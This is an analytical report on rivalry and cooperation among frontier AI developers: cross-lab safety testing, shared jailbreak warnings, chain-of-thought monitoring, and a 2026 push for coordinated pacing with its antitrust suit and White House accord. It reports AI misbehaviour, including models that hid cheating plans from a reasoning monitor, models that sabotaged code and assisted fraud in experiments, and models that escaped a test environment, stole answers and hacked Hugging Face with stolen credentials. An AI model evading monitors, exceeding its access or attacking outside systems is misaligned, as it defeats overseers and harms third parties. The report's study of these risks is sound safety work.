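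Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing. This is close to a direct statement that rivals affect how it uses its compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing the same way and concludes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the industry does. Both are predictions about a situation that hasn't occurred, and Anthropic doesn't say how much its numbers would change. Anthropic may also be a poor guide to other developers because, as a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

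Competition can also increase visible safety effort. A developer may test more thoroughly to win business customers, or publish more to get a better grade than its rivals. A simple comparison of developers could therefore show more safety spending where competition is stronger, even if the race as a whole reduces such spending.

Rivalry also keeps some of the evidence from the public. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them. If Anthropic's concern is genuine, developers have the most reason to withhold the details that would best show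 how fast they are moving, because those details would also help their rivals most.

Researchers could run a better test if developers logged when each model was ready, when safety work finished and when they released it. They could then compare one developer's delays when a rival was about to release a model with its delays in quieter months. An event that slowed one rival for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a late delivery of chips, would be even more informative, because it would change the competition and little else. But the few frontier developers each release only a few major models a year, so a single unusual release could change the result.

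## Safety knowledge that rival developers have shared

Rival developers have tested each other's models, exchanged warnings in private, agreed publicly on how models should reason, and written research papers together. Outsiders can usually find out what the developers shared, but it's much harder to tell whether a rival did anything differently afterwards.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their own models to avoid interrupting the tests. All the models were already on the market, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased one.

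OpenAI (2025) divided its tests into four groups:

| Test | What it measures | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's rules when a user asks it to break them | About as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Jailbreaking | Whether users can get around a model's safety training | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
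| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or works against them | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse |

Some of these comparisons favour Claude. In one test of instruction hierarchy, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to trick particular OpenAI models, so it expected Claude to do well. Other results understate Claude's performance. In one jailbreaking test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions.

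Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for other problems, including flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models. VentureBeat reports that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

Each company gave up some staff time for the exercise and let a main competitor publish an account of its weaknesses. The clearest benefit was to the companies' testing methods, and it's less clear that either company made its models safer. OpenAI wrote that the exercise led it to re-examine some of its own tests, and that it found the unusual scenarios Anthropic tried valuable. But it also wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the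 time it published the report, and it credited that model's better resistance to misuse partly to a training technique of its own.

Even this limited exchange ran into commercial rivalry. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI was using it to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the safety tests, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. But a rival can also use access granted for safety testing to study the product.

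Testing before release would be more useful, because the developer could still fix or delay the model. It would also reveal more. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the two companies may have tested only released models because they feared attracting competition regulators. In September 2026, The Information reported on the companies' possible next step in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

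A developer can also test its rivals' released models without an exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. The research team included people from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, and followed up an earlier study of models from across the industry. Such testing requires less trust than an exchange, but the testers normally have only the access the rival gives its customers.

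### A private channel for warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation for work on AI safety and security, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records. It covers three kinds of information:

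- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data.
- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a developer's systems or manipulate its models.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, if Google told OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI could train its models to resist it or add it to its safety tests. It couldn't use the information simply to build a more capable product.

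Developers probably lose the least by sharing information about vulnerabilities. Zou and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models could also defeat those of some commercial chatbots. A developer that reports a jailbreak may therefore protect its rivals' models without giving them a commercial advantage. It loses more by reporting a dangerous capability, since the report may reveal how advanced its unreleased models are. In Ding's model, described earlier, such a warning can make a rival hurry.

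Members of the Frontier Model Forum are using its information-sharing agreement, but almost all the public evidence about its effects comes from the Forum itself. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* stated that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also stated that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In May, the Forum reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

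The Forum didn't describe any of these improvements or say how many warnings members had exchanged. It serves its members and has an interest in reporting success. One participant in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of unpublished safety research, pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce it.

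One reported use of shared information is to detect adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's stronger model without permission. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies doing this, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. Distillation is a safety concern because it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). But the three companies also lose customers to copied models, so they would have reason to cooperate against distillation even if they cared only about profit. Their cooperation here is therefore weak evidence that they would share information that helped a rival at their own expense.

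Members have also started to agree on how to judge warnings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts that on June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed an industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks. (CVSS is a scale security teams use to rate software flaws.) Later in the year, the Forum released a scale for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide the range of those capabilities is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover.

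Without a common scale, a company that receives fifty reports from its rivals can't easily tell which to deal with first. A scale also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a serious flaw in its own model as minor. Executives from five of the six members welcomed the new scale, but it is a first version, and the Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

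The channel also doesn't include any Chinese developer or Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and its members may well be the companies that were most willing to cooperate anyway. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI model can read it for signs of trouble. For instance, a model that is about to cheat on a programming task may first write that it plans to do so.

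In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations asked developers to protect the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), argues that models often need to write down intermediate steps to complete hard tasks, so some of their planning is visible. It also warns that developers could easily lose this visibility. A model might drift away from ordinary language if training rewards only its final results, or hide its intentions if developers train its reasoning to look good. New designs might also let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

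Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can understand a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if a later one were harder to monitor. These recommendations come from individual researchers and don't bind their employers.

OpenAI had already published evidence for one of the warnings. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in the model's reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but the plans no longer appeared in its reasoning.

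This result is useful to rivals because a developer that checked only the written reasoning would find fewer plans to cheat and might conclude that its model had become more honest. The result gives other developers a reason to check what their models actually do, and it could help them avoid the same mistake with a frontier model.

Publishing the warning had little downside for OpenAI, apart from revealing something about how it trains models. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined in repeating the warning in the position paper a few months later, but that doesn't show that either company changed its training.

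Developers may also help rivals by disclosing accidents, as two incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test by an outside company, Irregular. The testers had mistakenly given the models internet access, and the website had the same name as a fictional company in the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure may have prompted the search that uncovered OpenAI's case, but the order of the announcements doesn't prove it.

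Keeping a model's reasoning readable may become expensive. Suppose a new design that reasons without words cuts the cost of running a model by a fifth. A developer that kept to readable reasoning while its rivals switched would have running costs 25% higher than theirs. If every developer kept to it, they would all miss the saving, but none would lose customers to rivals that had switched. They could also share tests and monitoring tools that work on readable reasoning, which would give each of them another reason to keep it. As in the stag hunt described earlier, this works only if developers can trust each other to keep to the norm.

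That trust is hard to build because rivals can't easily see each other's training, and several developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text. It also said that hiding the text let it leave the reasoning untrained, since customers would never see the unpolished version. Hiding the text therefore protects the reasoning from one pressure that could make it less readable, but it also stops rivals from checking that it remains readable. Outside testers with access to the full text could check this for them.

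### Research that rivals do together

Rivals can work together to find out which published safety methods don't work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. By adapting their methods to each defence, they defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally appeared to stop nearly every attack. A result like this can keep every developer from relying on a weak safeguard, and the three companies give up little by sharing it because it doesn't reveal how their own products work.

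### What developers keep to themselves

Developers have several reasons to withhold safety knowledge, and a private channel helps with some much more than with others.

Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with because a developer wants to keep them from its rivals in particular. A detailed account of a safety failure may reveal how a company trains its models, what data it uses or what its next model can do. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment, as described in the previous section. Limits on how a rival may use shared information help only partly, because researchers can't forget what they have read when they go back to other work.

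The main worry about sharing security knowledge is that outsiders will misuse it. If a developer published a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, criminals could use it before other developers had fixed their models. A private channel is clearly better than publication for such findings. The Forum plans to use its channel to share tools that are too sensitive to release publicly, and companies can still publish the general lesson later.

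Liability gives developers a reason to avoid even private sharing. A court or regulator could later use a written warning as evidence that the company knew about a danger before someone was hurt. The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities of an event that has already happened. It argues that companies would share less if telling a rival about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to the government. The concern is reasonable, but it also benefits the Forum's members, who would face less outside scrutiny if near misses were shared only voluntarily. Felstead adds that uncertainty about competition law can deter even cooperation that is probably legal. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share and on when the government might have to publish sensitive information they volunteer.

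Companies also withhold safety findings to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders may find this motive the hardest to detect, because a company can easily describe an embarrassing result as commercially sensitive. In the online discussion of unpublished research, one participant suggested that companies' lawyers and communications staff might allow researchers to share findings about extreme risks with rivals if the public wouldn't see them. The public would then know less about the danger, customers couldn't use the findings to choose a safer product, and independent researchers couldn't check them.

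### Whether publication is enough

One view is that developers don't need special arrangements because ordinary publication already spreads most safety methods. The best example is RLHF, which trains models using people's judgements. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google DeepMind) developed an early version together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), and other developers later adopted RLHF widely. Publication also reaches companies that would never join the Forum, including those in China.

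Researchers also carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, worked at DeepMind, then led safety research at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Departing employees can't legally take confidential documents, but they can hardly forget what they learned about what works.

RLHF is an unusually favourable case because it also improved the product. Its success doesn't show that rival developers would adopt a published method that made their models slower or more expensive.

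The opposing view is that the most useful findings stay private. Papers usually describe methods that worked, but a rival trying to avoid a disaster might learn more from failed safeguards, successful attacks and undisclosed near misses. Developers also have the most reason to withhold these findings.

The two views are partly about different kinds of knowledge. Publication has worked well for general methods, particularly those that also improve the product. It works less well for vulnerabilities that can still be exploited, which are dangerous to publish, and for failures that make a company look bad. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of these vulnerabilities and failures they know about, and each company knows only what it has found itself.

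The Forum could publish, without exposing any member's secrets, how many vulnerabilities members reported each year, how often a reported flaw also affected another member's models, and how long that member took to fix it. If most reports described flaws that the recipients already knew about, that would support the view that publication and ordinary testing are nearly enough. The case for sharing more would be strong if members often discovered serious flaws in their own models only because a rival had warned them.

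## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, rival American developers said publicly that AI might have to advance more slowly. Their leaders then signed a safety accord at the White House that set no limit on speed. Meanwhile, some of their customers sued them, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

### A breach and a petition

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

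On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, and then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its test had caused it. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI deactivated the other, a more capable research prototype.

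Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would also slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

A developer can therefore sometimes slow down alone despite competition, but OpenAI probably had unusually strong reasons to do so. Its models had just attacked other companies, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new rules. It also needed to find out what had gone wrong before it trained similar models. Axios doesn't report how long the pause lasted, so it's hard to judge how much it set OpenAI back against its competitors.

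On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that automated AI research might accelerate AI development, and that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that society would have the option of buying time, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

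The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Employees of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) were notably absent.

People who sign a petition aren't a representative sample of their colleagues, but these signers knew how their companies made decisions, so their description of the pressure is some evidence that it exists. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, so the signers weren't defying their employers, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A company that wants to keep racing could comfortably endorse a text that describes slowing down as a job for governments.

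The Decoder points out that the signers disagreed among themselves. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signers of playing down that danger. Mowshowitz agreed that the text understated the danger but argued that a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures.

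The American government had already slowed individual developers. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Restricting one company at a time can change who is ahead without slowing the others. Experts told Nolan that developers wanted a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once.

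### Amodei's proposals and the first replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

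Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this needs government support because it would be legally difficult.
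3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as it's possible to verify compliance.

In this plan, pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are, rather than halting training. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

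Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Letting evaluators in takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it doesn't require the company to train more slowly. Amodei left limits on speed to the second step, where rivals would accept them too, and argued that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice anyone's commercial advantage. His argument follows the logic of a common rule, which leaves each developer's odds of winning unchanged.

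Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Neither man specified a speed, a date or a model to delay, so agreeing to slow down committed them to little. Altman's promise of access was more substantial, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

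Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Both remarks soon appeared in a legal complaint.

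### Why rivals may not be free to agree on speed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only when two or more parties act together, so it does not cover OpenAI delaying a model because of its own test results. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other a three-month delay, that would be an agreement, and their subscribers would pay the same price for products that improve more slowly.

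Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the good and bad effects on competition. A limit on speed doesn't clearly fit either category. It resembles a limit on output because companies would agree to supply less of something their customers want, but it also resembles a safety standard, which courts usually judge by its effects.

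A good motive may not be enough to defend a joint slowdown under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. Developers who say they must slow down together because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

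Exchanges of safety findings are much easier to defend. If Google tells OpenAI how to block a jailbreak, both companies remain free to decide what to build and when to release it. The risk grows if they also discuss release dates or product plans. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards. He thinks regulators could reasonably distinguish safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output. But Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless.

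The table gives a rough guide to the different kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Example | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer slows down by its own decision | OpenAI's slowdown of Astra | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals exchange safety findings | A warning about a jailbreak | Usually low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Rivals write safety standards together | Common tests before release | Moderate, and higher if the standards control release dates |
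| Rivals agree on a limit to speed | A shared cap on research compute | High |
| Rivals ask the government for a limit | The July statement | Very low, because the law protects joint requests to government |
| Developers obey a limit set by law | A legal cap on research compute | Very low, because the government made the decision |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that uncertainty about the law can deter even legal cooperation. Some employees were aware of the problem from the start. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, said a slowdown would raise "a host of" antitrust issues.

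Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, as Stan reports, and suggested that the government mediate. Another option, requested by the Frontier Model Forum's director, is for regulators to publish guidance on what rivals may share. A waiver is hard to keep narrow, because companies that discuss how quickly to improve their models are also discussing when their products will reach the market. Guidance can specify in more detail which conversations are permitted and which are forbidden, and regulators can revise it as they learn. However, it doesn't bind the courts or stop private customers from suing.

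### The lawsuit

On September 18, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as paying users. They want to represent other customers too, and they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They are seeking three times their losses, as the law allows, and a court order against the alleged agreement.

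Stan explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public remarks, citing no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favourable replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination might be illegal, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

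Companies can endorse the same idea without making an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust case can't proceed on just similar behaviour by competitors and a bare claim that they conspired. Altman's reply to Amodei could be read as an opinion about what the industry should do. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more because it confirms contact between rivals, but a court would need to know what they discussed. Several weeks of work on shared safety tests would be much easier to defend than negotiations over release dates.

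The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed customers, which would be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models. No ruling on the complaint had been reported by early December.

The suit may still have affected the companies' behaviour. It gave their lawyers a reason to discourage further public exchanges about speed, which are one way for rivals to build the confidence that joint pacing requires. It also gave companies that didn't want to slow down a respectable excuse. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company was acting out of legal caution or using it as an excuse.

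### The White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

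1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

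The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

On the same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). During Altman's presentation, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team like the one in the second layer could find a serious problem and still fail to change anything. The outside auditor and the board committee are meant to address this weakness, but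 how well they do depends on how independent they are. As Gan notes, the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so customers and rivals may never learn what the auditors found.

The accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, although an auditor assessing a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. The accord has nothing like the second step's limits on speed. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start".

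Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. In the takeoff model described earlier, three racing developers each accept a month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard (1.39 at full speed) by at least 0.0825. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The higher threshold still applies under the accord, because each company chooses how much compute to spend on capability research and gains as much as before by arriving early. Writing the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't change these incentives.

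The audits could still make AI safer by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, though in Gan's model the developers would cancel part of the gain by going faster. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits would work. The audits might also slow developers in a way the model leaves out. If an auditor found a serious flaw and the board stopped training until staff fixed it, the audit would work as a temporary speed limit. The accord says companies should fix the problems they find, but it doesn't say they should stop work in the meantime.

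### What developers did next

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would limit speed so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and pace frontier development more generally. By then, Anthropic had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

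This moved the effort from an understanding between companies towards a government rule. A law would remove most of the antitrust problem and bind developers that had never agreed to slow down, but it would take longer. Amodei had warned in September of severe damage within 6 to 12 months, and by November there was only an outline of the legislation.

Developers kept releasing new models. In late October, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among the models it tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Artificial Analysis then ranked Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The lead had changed within weeks, and in many of the models of racing described earlier, developers find it hardest to hold back when the race is that close.

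Developers could have slowed down and still made these releases. A developer may have trained much of a November model before September. Pacing in Amodei's sense also allows further releases, so a company could lengthen the gap between its models from three months to five and still release one that autumn. A fall in the rate of improvement, or in the share of compute that goes to capability research, would be better evidence of whether developers slowed down.

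### Objections to slowing down together

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, welcomed the accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. If safety is each company's own responsibility, a developer that believes it is moving too fast is free to slow down today. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't prevent this, so the developer needs no waiver. OpenAI's pause shows that slowing down is possible. This is a fair objection to any executive who warns of catastrophe within a year but keeps training at full speed.

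The reply is that a developer that slows down alone reduces risk much less, and gives up more, than if all developers slowed down together. In Gan's model, if one of three developers nearly stops its capability research, it achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that all three would, and it gives up most of its chance of winning the commercial prize. This justifies asking for a common rule but not doing nothing until one arrives, because 27% of a large reduction is still worth having. A developer can also take steps that barely slow it down, such as giving evaluators access.

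Others suspected that the proposal would protect the leading companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B. If a rule delays both by a year, A keeps its six-month lead. If the rule instead stops both at a certain level of capability until safety research catches up, A could lose its lead. If A has to wait there for nine months, B has caught up after six. Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing works the second way, and the leader gives up the most. Amodei's essay mentions limits on the rate of progress, which could take either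 form. Compulsory audits and evaluators would favour large companies under both designs, because a small developer would have to spend a larger share of its budget on them.

Support from rivals Altman and Musk is weak evidence that the plan doesn't serve Anthropic alone. They would have had reason to oppose a rule that locked in Anthropic's lead, but neither accepted any particular limit.

Karpf also questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and calls the current race between a few lightly regulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf concludes that power should be taken away from people like Amodei, because regulation is what changes a market's incentives.

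Amodei's answer has two parts. First, Anthropic wants legislation. On the day of the September essay, its head of public policy called for a law requiring tests of frontier models and letting the government block unsafe ones. Second, competition can harm safety but can also improve it, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down. Once a few did, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for inexpensive practices to spread. It's less likely to work for a long delay, which could hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits.

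The objection about China is strongest against an agreement limited to American companies. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down would let China, whose freely available models are closing the gap, take the lead. In that case, a slowdown by American developers alone could last only as long as their lead over Chinese developers.

Amodei would lengthen that lead by keeping the most advanced chips from China while negotiating with its government. Each policy may make the other harder, because China has less reason to trust a country that is trying to hold it back. Still, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The governments could use a hotline to warn each other of a disaster, but a limit on training would require inspections or other ways to detect secret projects. Experts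 quoted by Nolan compare such a deal to nuclear arms control, with verification and restraint on both sides.

### How events compare with the models

Axios describes the developers' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Their public remarks sound more like a stag hunt, but remarks alone can't show which it is, because a developer that planned to break an agreement would have the same reason to praise it publicly as one that planned to keep it.

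In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts only if the danger is high enough, developers learn of each other's advances soon enough, and they can respond to them. The Hugging Face incident suggests that American developers weren't learning of each other's advances soon enough. The most capable model involved was unreleased, and OpenAI itself needed days to connect the attack with its own testing. Embedded evaluators could help, but only if news of a breakthrough reached rivals quickly. An evaluator who reported only to the company being evaluated would give competitors no reason to hold back.

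A common rule would need the same kind of monitoring because, as Gan points out, a developer that secretly sped up while all the others kept to a limit would improve its own chance of winning.

Developers also need to agree roughly on how dangerous the race is. In July, OpenAI endorsed the idea that the world would need pacing "at some point in the future", while some of its own researchers thought survival already depended on it. By September, Amodei and Altman both said the time had come, so the breach and the summer's rapid progress may have narrowed the disagreement. Neither said how much slower AI should advance, though agreeing to give up a month is very different from agreeing to give up two years.

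The accord set no speed limit, which fits Gan's model but also has several other possible explanations. The president opposed new safety rules and treated American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, which made any slowdown politically risky. Anthropic was about to sell shares, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and the lawsuit was 11 days old. Any of these could have kept a limit out of the text, even if every developer had privately wanted one.

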